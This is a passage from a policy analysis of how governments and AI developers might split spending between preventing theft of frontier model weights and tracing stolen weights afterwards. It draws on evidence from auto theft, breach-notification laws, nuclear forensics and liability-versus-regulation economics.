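In Mexico, trackers displaced some car thefts to other states. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, studied a scheme in which Ford installed Lojack in certain new models in four states and advertised which ones had it. He compared insurance reports of theft from before and after the scheme began, covering 1999 to 2004. Thefts of protected cars fell by 48%, or about 119 a year, but thefts of the same models in other states rose by about 22 a year, offsetting roughly a fifth of the reduction.

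If the United States announced that it would trace and punish the theft of American weights, some thieves might turn to developers elsewhere. Those developers would face more thefts and have to spend more on prevention, while American developers could spend less. Judging by car theft in Mexico, total thefts would still fall, but thieves have far fewer frontier models than cars to choose from, so the share of thefts that shifts to other developers could be very different.

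### What breach-notification laws did to companies

Between 2003 and 2018, every American state passed a law requiring companies to tell people when someone stole their personal data. Lawmakers hoped the embarrassment and cost would make companies guard data better, which is the exposure argument applied to customer records.

Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) tested the laws in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* They used identity-theft reports to the Federal Trade Commission for each state and half-year from 2002 to 2009 (800 observations). Because states passed their laws at different times, the researchers could compare changes in states that already had a law with changes in those that didn't, while controlling for permanent differences between states and for national trends. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft by 6.1% on average (5.7% in an earlier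 version of the paper).

The laws could have reduced identity theft in two ways. Companies might have improved their security, or customers who received a warning might have cancelled their cards and checked their accounts. The study measured identity theft, not security spending, so it can't separate the two effects. Counting breaches wouldn't have easily solved this problem, because the laws made companies report breaches that they would once have kept quiet. Governments would have the same difficulty with model weights, since better forensics would uncover more thefts even if fewer were taking place.

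Later studies make the effect on companies look weaker. In *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, Kesari (2024) compared each state that adopted a rule with a weighted mix of other states that had previously followed a similar path. Requiring companies to tell customers about breaches and giving customers a right to sue each reduced identity-theft reports by only about 3% to 5%. Requiring companies to tell a state regulator reduced them by about 10%, but requiring companies to announce breaches they considered low-risk increased them by about 5%. Kesari concludes that helping consumers protect themselves worked best and that punishing companies by damaging their reputations may be counterproductive.

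Vaaler tried to measure breaches directly, using yearly data from all 50 states and Washington, D.C., from 2005 to 2019. He found that the laws had no effect on the number or size of breaches, and the early drop in identity theft faded over the longer period. He estimates that the number of breaches fell by about 3%, but the usual margin of error runs from a fall of 23% to a rise of 21%. That range could include a moderate improvement in security, especially if the laws made companies report more breaches. Still, the results give little support to the hope that exposing breaches greatly improves how companies protect data.

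The part of the laws that clearly helped, which let customers cancel their credit cards, doesn't carry over to weights because nobody can cancel a stolen model. That leaves the pressure on the company. Romanosky and colleagues cite earlier work that found companies' share prices fell only 0.6% on the day they disclosed a privacy breach, and soon recovered. For a company worth $500 billion, 0.6% is $3 billion. If exposure cost a developer $3 billion instead of $10 billion, raising the chance of exposure from 10% to 50% would raise l from 1.3 to 2.5. If the number of attempts also halved, the developer's spending would barely change, falling from about $177 million to $173 million.

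Weights matter much more to a frontier developer's business than customer records do to a shop's, so investors might react more strongly to a disclosed theft. But the breach-law evidence doesn't support the guess that exposure would triple a developer's loss. The results for regulators are more useful. A duty to report suspected theft to a government agency, in confidence if necessary, would probably do more than public shaming and would give investigators fresher logs.

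### The nuclear comparison

Uranium and plutonium carry traces of how they were made, including impurities and the proportions of different isotopes (versions of an element that differ in mass). Investigators can compare these traces with samples from known facilities and, in principle, work out which country produced the material in a smuggled package or a terrorist's bomb.

Michael Levi's *Deterring State Sponsorship of Nuclear Terrorism* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2008) considers how tracing nuclear material to its source might discourage a government from giving it to terrorists. Tracing might also push a government to guard its own material better, since a bomb made from a poorly guarded stockpile would lead back to the country that owned it. That country would then face blame, or worse, even if it had not meant to help the terrorists.

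A lineage test for model weights resembles nuclear forensics in that both identify the source of the material, which may not be the thief, so they put pressure on a careless owner even when the thief escapes.

But threatening to punish careless owners can backfire. A government that fears punishment for losing uranium has a reason to hide the loss while the material could still be recovered, and to refuse to provide samples for comparison. A developer that expects heavy penalties has the same reason to hide a theft of its weights. The problem is easier to manage for weights, because a government can order its own developers to hand over fingerprints and logs, while no one can easily give orders to a nuclear-armed state. A government's threat to fine a company under its own laws is also much more believable than a threat to punish Russia for losing uranium.

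Nobody can test the nuclear argument properly, because no terrorist has ever set off a nuclear bomb. Countries have also improved their security for other reasons. Russia's improvements after the Soviet Union collapsed owed much to American money, which suggests that paying for better guards can work where a threat might not. The comparison makes it plausible that forensics raises spending on prevention, but it doesn't show by how much.

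### When a mandated minimum solves the problem

Forensics affects how much a developer spends on prevention only because the developer chooses the amount. Governments can instead make companies pay for harm afterwards (liability) or require certain precautions beforehand (regulation). The economist Steven Shavell compared the two in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), using four considerations that apply fairly well to weight theft.

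| Consideration | General rule | For weight theft |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk | Liability works better if the company does | Developers know their own systems, but intelligence agencies know the attackers |
| Whether the company can pay for the harm | Regulation works better if it can't | The harm could exceed what a developer is worth |
| Whether the company might escape a lawsuit | Regulation works better if it might | Many thefts may never come to light |
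| Administrative costs | Liability is often cheaper, because courts act only after harm | Only a handful of frontier developers need inspecting |

In the example, the developer would choose the best budget on its own if liability always made it pay the $8 billion that a theft costs other people, because its loss would then equal society's. If a court made it pay after only three thefts in ten, its expected loss per theft, l, would be 2 + 0.3 × 8 = $4.4 billion. With attempts halved, it would then spend about $230 million, slightly more than the $220 million it spent before forensics and well below the best figure of $310 million.

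Better forensics makes liability more effective by raising the share of thefts that lead to a court case. Courts could also multiply damages to make up for the thefts that never reach them. If three in ten thefts led to a case, courts would have to award about $27 billion for $8 billion of harm. That might bankrupt a young company, and damages beyond what a company can pay give it no further reason to prevent theft.

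Shavell's reasoning therefore favours regulation for the most serious thefts. If the government required security equivalent to the $310 million budget, the rule would determine what the developers in the example spend, because none of them would spend that much voluntarily. Neither the hope of rescue nor a drop in attempts could reduce that spending. If forensics then halved the attempts, the chance of theft would fall from 2% to 1%, so forensics would add to prevention instead of partly replacing it.

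Even a minimum that is too low reduces the risk of theft. With $200 million spent on prevention, an attempt succeeds about 12% of the time. If forensics halves the number of attempts, the chance of theft is about 3%, compared with 5% if the developer is allowed to cut its budget to $150 million.

A minimum removes the moral hazard only if three things are true. It has to be higher than what the developer would choose for itself, because forensics can still reduce any spending above the minimum. The government also has to check what the money achieves. A company can spend $310 million on software that a state's hackers know how to get around, so the rule should specify measures, such as those in a security level, and require skilled testers to attack them. Finally, the government has to update the rule as attackers improve, or a demanding minimum will become an easy one within a few years.

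The lumpiness of security spending is also an argument for regulation. A developer that wouldn't build an isolated facility at a × l = 1 or 1.5 won't respond to a modest increase in its liability, but a rule can require it to build one. The government would need to be fairly sure that the facility is worth its cost, because an unnecessary one would waste $300 million.

Shavell argued that liability and regulation often work best together. Some developers will have more dangerous models, or attract more thieves, than the regulator assumed when it set the minimum security standard, and liability gives them a reason to exceed it. If lawmakers protected every company that meets the standard from lawsuits, developers would have no reason to spend more than it requires to protect other people. A better compromise might be to let compliance reduce damages without eliminating them, and to deny the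 reduction to a developer that conceals a theft.

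## Dividing a budget between prevention and forensics

A government that makes developers meet a minimum security standard can still spend its own money on prevention, such as secure buildings, staff vetting and practice attacks, or on forensics, such as lineage tests, investigators and spies who look for stolen models. The best split depends mainly on who the likely thieves are and what they would do with the weights.

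### A procedure for the split

1. Name the thieves to be deterred and say what each would do with the weights. A company that sells a stolen model and an intelligence service that hides one call for different defences.
2. Estimate p and q for each thief, as a range if necessary.
3. Pay first for measures that help with both prevention and tracing.
4. Spend each further dollar where it cuts the expected loss most. The expected loss is the chance of an attempt, times the chance that it succeeds, times the harm from a theft.
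5. Review the split when models or security change.

The best evidence about p comes from practice attacks on the developer's systems by skilled people. Without such tests, the developer's security level gives a rough idea of p. The Financial Times reported on December 4, 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. SL3 is meant to stop organised criminals and insiders, so a state that made the weights a priority would probably have a good chance of getting them.

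Estimating q means multiplying the probabilities of each step, from someone seeing the suspect model to the government imposing a penalty. A government could test some of these steps with a drill. One team would take a developer's model, train it further, disguise it and hide it among several hundred unrelated models, and another team would try to find it. A drill can't show how often spies would find a model on an isolated network, or whether the president would act, so those estimates will stay rough.

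### Four ways to spend the money

The example uses the same values as before, in billions of dollars: V = 10, C = 0.5 and S = 10. Prevention lowers p from 0.9 to 0.2. With forensics, q is 0.8 for a thief who sells the model openly, but only 0.16 for one who hides it. A thief tries whenever p(V − qS) − C is positive. The last column assumes that each theft costs society $10 billion and that each thief gets one chance to try.

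| What the government pays for | Open seller's average gain | Hider's average gain | Expected loss from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8.5 | 8.5 | 18 |
| Prevention only | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Forensics only | 1.3 | 7.1 | 18 |
| Both | −0.1 | 1.2 | 2 |

Forensics by itself makes theft much less profitable for the open seller, but both thieves still try, so society loses as much as if it had done nothing. Prevention by itself doesn't deter either thief, but it cuts the loss by more than three-quarters because most attempts fail. Only the combination makes the open seller stay away:

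0.2 × (10 − 0.8 × 10) − 0.5 = −0.1

That result is fragile. If the thief expected a penalty of 9 instead of 10, its average gain would be slightly above zero and it would attempt the theft. It could also steal the weights and hide them. Even if hiding them reduced their value to 7, the average gain would be 0.2 × (7 − 1.6) − 0.5, or about 0.6.

The hider keeps trying to steal the weights in every row, and only prevention limits the resulting harm to society. The hider would give up if p fell below about 6%. Getting p that low would cost about $120 million more than getting it to 20%, under the cost formula used earlier for developers' spending.

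### What to buy first

Some measures are worth buying whichever thief the government fears, because they help to stop a theft and to trace one afterwards.

| Measure | Help with prevention | Help with tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Access logs, kept for years on a separate system | Staff notice an odd request while there is still time to block it | Investigators learn who opened which version, and when |
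| Monitoring of outgoing data | Staff cut the connection before much of the file has left | The records give the date, the route and the receiving server |
| Custody records, which list every copy of the weights and who holds it | The developer finds spare copies and deletes them | Investigators can work out which copy the thief took |
| Fingerprints lodged with a trusted body | Almost none | Accusers have a dated reference made before the theft |

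Model fingerprints prevent almost no thefts, but they are so cheap that this barely matters. The developer has to deposit them before accusing anyone, though, and a laboratory that several countries trust would be a better place to deposit them than an American agency.

Most of the other measures should come with SL3. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) turns that level into 262 controls against 31 kinds of attack, and estimates that a developer could put them in place within six to 12 months. RAND adapted the controls from a US government catalogue that has a section on logging and audits. A developer that implements them properly should therefore have most of the records an investigator would want, though SL3 doesn't necessarily require it to keep them for long enough.

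Rehearsals are another inexpensive measure. *AI Security Priorities* points out that standard plans for responding to a break-in mostly don't cover model theft. It recommends exercises in which developers and officials act out such a theft and find out who has the authority to shut things down. A rehearsal would also show whether the developer's lawyers will let investigators see the logs.

### Where the next dollar does most good

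After these purchases, comparing prevention with forensics requires some guess about V, which no government knows. Suppose security has brought p down to 10%, and officials think V is equally likely to be anything from $5 billion to $15 billion. The thief tries if

V > C ÷ p + qS = 5 + 10q

| | Hider (q = 0.16) | Open seller (q = 0.80) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the thief tries | 84% | 20% |
| Expected loss to society | $840m | $200m |
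| Saving from cutting p to 9% | $134m | $70m |
| Saving from raising q by one percentage point | $10m | $10m |

Cutting p by one percentage point is therefore worth about 13 times as much as raising q by one point against the hider, and seven times as much against the open seller. Under the earlier cost formula, cutting p from 10% to 9% costs about $10.5 million, so against the hider, raising q by a point is the better buy only if it costs less than about $800,000.

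Forensics compares better with prevention when there are several developers, because one group of investigators can serve all of them, while each developer has to buy its own security. If the same thief threatened five developers, raising q by one point would save $50 million and would be the better buy if it cost less than about $4 million. Nobody has estimated what a point on q costs. The first points are probably cheap because they come from logs and fingerprints. Later ones, especially against a thief who tries to hide, would require spies inside foreign governments, whom a government can't recruit at will.

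Better machines don't stop a state that can recruit the right insiders, so beyond some point the money should go to staff vetting or forensics. Forensics is also limited, because q can't exceed the chance that the government acts on a solved case.

For most governments, this suggests buying cheap forensics first, then spending on prevention until its returns diminish, and only then buying expensive forensics.

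### How experts ranked the options in 2026

Irregular, an AI security company, and RAND led the work on *AI Security Priorities*, which is the closest thing to an expert vote on how to spend the money. The researchers interviewed five experts and drew up a list of about 60 possible projects. They then held a workshop where 14 people from industry, government and civil society added ideas and scored each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts scored how much effort each would take. The researchers also searched for existing work on each project, and calculated cost-effectiveness as

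importance ÷ (effort × (number of existing efforts + 1))

The importance scores were converted to a steeper scale before they were averaged. On this scale a 5 counts as 100, a 4 as 10, a 3 as 1, a 2 as 0 and a 1 as −10, so the average depends mostly on how many people gave a project the top score.

Experts ranked a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI systems as the most important project, with an average score of 46.89. Sharing threat intelligence with developers scored 46.75, and rules for what AI agents may do scored 46.00. If 14 or fewer people voted, the only votes that produce an average of 46.89 are four 5s, two 4s, two 3s and one 2. If one of the 4s had been a 3, the strategy would have come third. The experts also disagreed about it more than they did about the average project. First place is therefore weak evidence that deterrence matters more than the projects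 just below it, though it clearly belongs near the top.

The deterrence strategy scored 0.18 for cost-effectiveness and missed the top ten. A public collection of security guidance ranked first with 2.29, although its importance was only 8.75. But "cost" in this ranking includes effort and difficulty of coordination as well as money. A deterrence strategy needs little money, so its low score reflects the time it would take from senior officials more than its effect on a budget.

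Neither top ten includes lineage tests or any other way of recognising a stolen model. The closest items concern sharing information and responding to incidents. It isn't clear whether the experts scored lineage tests low or never considered them. Most of the participants worked on cybersecurity or policy, and the tests have developed quickly, so the omission isn't strong evidence that the tests are a poor investment.

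Some contributors had a financial interest in the results, which they disclosed. Irregular sells practice attacks, evaluations and audits to developers and governments. Two of its co-founders co-wrote the paper and hold shares in the company, and its staff helped design the interviews and the workshop. Audit methods and standards for practice attacks had the second- and third-highest cost-effectiveness scores. RAND sent the paper to independent reviewers and told them about these interests, but reviewers can't easily tell how a question's wording affected a vote. Irregular has no obvious stake in a deterrence strategy, so that result is a bit easier to trust.

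### What the deterrence strategy would contain

*AI Security Priorities* proposes a detailed, mostly secret document telling American officials how to respond to different kinds of attack, and a short public statement telling other governments roughly what to expect. Officials would write the public statement after the secret document and draw on it.

Outside researchers could do some of the preparation. They could work out which responses are proportionate to the theft of weights, the sabotage of a data centre or the coercion of an employee. They could also list the legal powers the government already has and study how rival states would read different threats. Only officials can do the rest, which is to get the National Security Council, the intelligence agencies and several departments to agree on a text. No office is currently responsible for this.

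According to the proposal, the US government usually identifies who carried out a major cyber operation, but proving it in public is harder. If so, lineage tests may be most valuable as public evidence, since outsiders can repeat them on any model that is on sale.

The proposal also acknowledges a risk in announcing the policy. A government that declares certain models vital national assets tells its rivals which ones are worth stealing and hints that it doubts its own defences. That worry is fair, but rivals presumably already know which models are best, and the statement could avoid naming particular models or companies.

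### Who should pay for what

The division below is based on which tasks only developers or only governments can do, and on the fact that companies bear only part of the harm from a theft.

| Task | Who should pay | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Security up to SL4 | Developers | It protects their own business |
| SL5 sites | Mostly government | The benefit goes mainly to the public, and only the state can provide counterintelligence |
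| Staff vetting | Government, with developers choosing who needs it | Companies can't legally or practically check for foreign recruitment |
| Practice attacks at the level of a state | Government | The people with the skills work for it |
| Logs, custody records and fingerprints | Developers, under a legal duty | Only they can create the records |
| Lineage research and the trusted body that holds the fingerprints | Several governments together | Every developer benefits |
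| Attribution and penalties | Government | No company can impose sanctions |

The timings in *AI Security Priorities* fit this division. It estimates that developers will reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with their own money, but that SL5 will take five years or more, with active help from national security agencies. Counting from 2026, SL5 would arrive in 2031 at the earliest, later than the SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029.

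Government funding should pay for security beyond what developers would buy anyway. A grant for ordinary logging just saves a developer money, while paying part of the cost of an isolated facility might lead it to build one. The government could also promise to buy AI services only from developers whose security it has checked. This makes good security profitable without a new subsidy, but it has little effect on developers that don't want government customers.

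Vetting employees is a clear case for government help. North Korean operatives have used stolen identities to get remote jobs at American companies, sometimes connecting through rooms full of laptops in the United States. An ordinary check of criminal records and past employers can miss them. Government vetting also looks at foreign contacts, finances and travel, and it repeats the checks later. But it can drive away talented researchers who have family abroad or value their privacy, so it makes sense to limit it to people with access to the weights.

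### The case for putting prevention first

The strongest argument for prevention is that the thief still has the model after being penalized. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that thieves wouldn't face the legal, commercial or reputational pressures that make companies careful with their models. Some of the harm would therefore fall on people outside the dispute between the two governments.

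Prevention also takes much longer to arrange. The same review says that securing the hardware supply and the buildings would probably take years, whereas a president could sign a sanctions order in a week. A government can make up for much of a year's neglect of forensics if developers have kept their records, but neglecting the buildings for a year delays them by a year.

Good security also works against people whom penalties hardly deter, such as criminals who expect not to be caught and employees acting out of conviction. It doesn't depend on the state of trade talks. Some of the money should still go to forensics, because its cheapest measures cost so little.

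A developer can overdo prevention, however. Strict limits on access slow research, and staff who find them unbearable may copy files to unmonitored places. If security puts the developer a year behind a less careful rival, the most capable weights will be the rival's, and they will be less well guarded. A minimum standard for all developers in a country removes that problem among domestic rivals but not foreign ones.

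### The case for relying more on consequences

Many people who work on cyber conflict think governments already rely too heavily on defence. *Beyond Denial*, a Stimson Center event to launch a report on cyber deterrence, presented defence and resilience strategies as falling short and called for more accountability through measures such as legal proceedings and sanctions. It focused on attacks on hospitals and infrastructure, which happen so often that there is plenty of evidence defence alone hasn't stopped them.

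The argument applies to model weights mainly where it concerns penalties for failed attempts. These penalties discourage a state from trying repeatedly until it succeeds, and they cost far less than armed guards.

Penalties can also cover distillation, which weight security does little to prevent. A rule against selling unlawfully copied models could apply to both distillers and weight thieves, if lawmakers could agree on what counts as unlawful distillation.

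But the threat still has to be effective. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that once somebody publishes a model's weights, export controls can help only if they target the right chokepoints. If a thief published stolen weights, a ban on exporting the file would be pointless, but controls on advanced chips might still make it harder to run many copies.

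The main obstacle to imposing consequences for theft is a lack of political commitment, as the American response to distillation shows, and more money for investigators would not fix that. The sensible split is therefore to spend most of the money on prevention and have senior officials give considerable attention to penalties, starting with a modest one that the government is sure to impose.

### Weight security and international agreements

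A budget based only on theft would leave out another use of weight security. Countries may one day agree to restrict how they use the most powerful models, for instance by banning their use in weapons design. Inspectors would then have to know about every running copy, since someone could use one unmonitored copy to break the rules.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests keeping a model's weights inside the data centre where the developer trained it, or a small number of others. If the weights can't leave, inspectors know where the model runs and can monitor it there. The study rates the feasibility as medium and estimates the work would take one to five years. It lists strong weight security among the mechanisms countries need to start on early, because an agreement reached in a hurry after a disaster would leave no time to build it.

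Securing weights under an international agreement is harder than guarding them against foreign thieves. Ordinary weight security treats the home government as an ally that can vet staff and supply guards. Here, the home government is the party most likely to cheat, and it controls those people. The other countries would need their own inspectors on site, or security equipment that both sides had helped design. A national SL5 facility would provide part of the necessary security, but it would not convince a rival by itself.

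The alternatives look weaker. Developers could encrypt the weights so that only approved chips can read them, but a state might extract the key from a chip. More speculatively, they could keep a small part of the model in a monitored centre, so that no copy elsewhere works without it. Countries could also restrict nearly all AI chips, which would take two to six years by the study's estimate. That would be very difficult if a few dozen chips were enough to run the model, and probably impossible if it ran on home computers.

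Forensics could help enforce such an agreement. If inspectors found a model at an undeclared site, a lineage test could show that it came from the weights a country had promised to keep in one place. That would prove a violation, but it would not recover the copy or reveal how many others there were.

Strong weight security might also make an agreement unnecessary for a while. According to the study, if the United States kept its lead through chip export controls and very good security, it could regulate the most advanced models by domestic law. Weight security is therefore useful with or without an agreement, which is another reason to start on the parts that take longest.

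### When to change the split

A government should probably review the split at least once a year, and whenever a developer releases a much more capable model. The value of older weights usually falls, which makes existing security more effective at deterring theft. If an attempt costs $0.5 billion and has a 20% chance of success, a thief that cares about its average gain has no reason to try to steal weights worth less than $2.5 billion, even without forensics. Guarding an old model is mostly a waste of money once free models match it.

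Better AI could have the opposite effect by making attacks cheaper. RAND's strongest class of attacker is roughly a team of 1,000 skilled people, which few states can put together. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that such an operation might one day look more like 100,000 AI systems working at expert level. More states could then afford an attempt, and the estimates of p and C would both need to change.

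Some signs suggest that the current split is wrong:

- **Practice attackers copy the weights and nobody notices.** The developer needs better logs and monitoring before it or the government buys anything more ambitious.
- **Lineage tests keep improving, but investigators rarely get a suspect model to test.** Money for the tests should go to intelligence or to prevention.
- **Investigators solve cases and the government doesn't act.** More forensics won't raise q until somebody settles on a penalty that the government is willing to impose.
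- **Developers do worse in practice attacks as the forensics budget grows.** They may be relying on the government to rescue them, so it should raise the security minimum.
- **Thieves turn to bribery or distillation.** The locks on the weights are probably good enough for now, and the next dollar should go to staff vetting or to detecting suspicious customers.
- **Investigators find a match after the developer has deleted its logs.** A rule on keeping records would cost little and should have come first.
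- **Researchers regularly get around the security rules to do their work.** The measures are too strict or badly designed, and the real p is higher than the official estimate.
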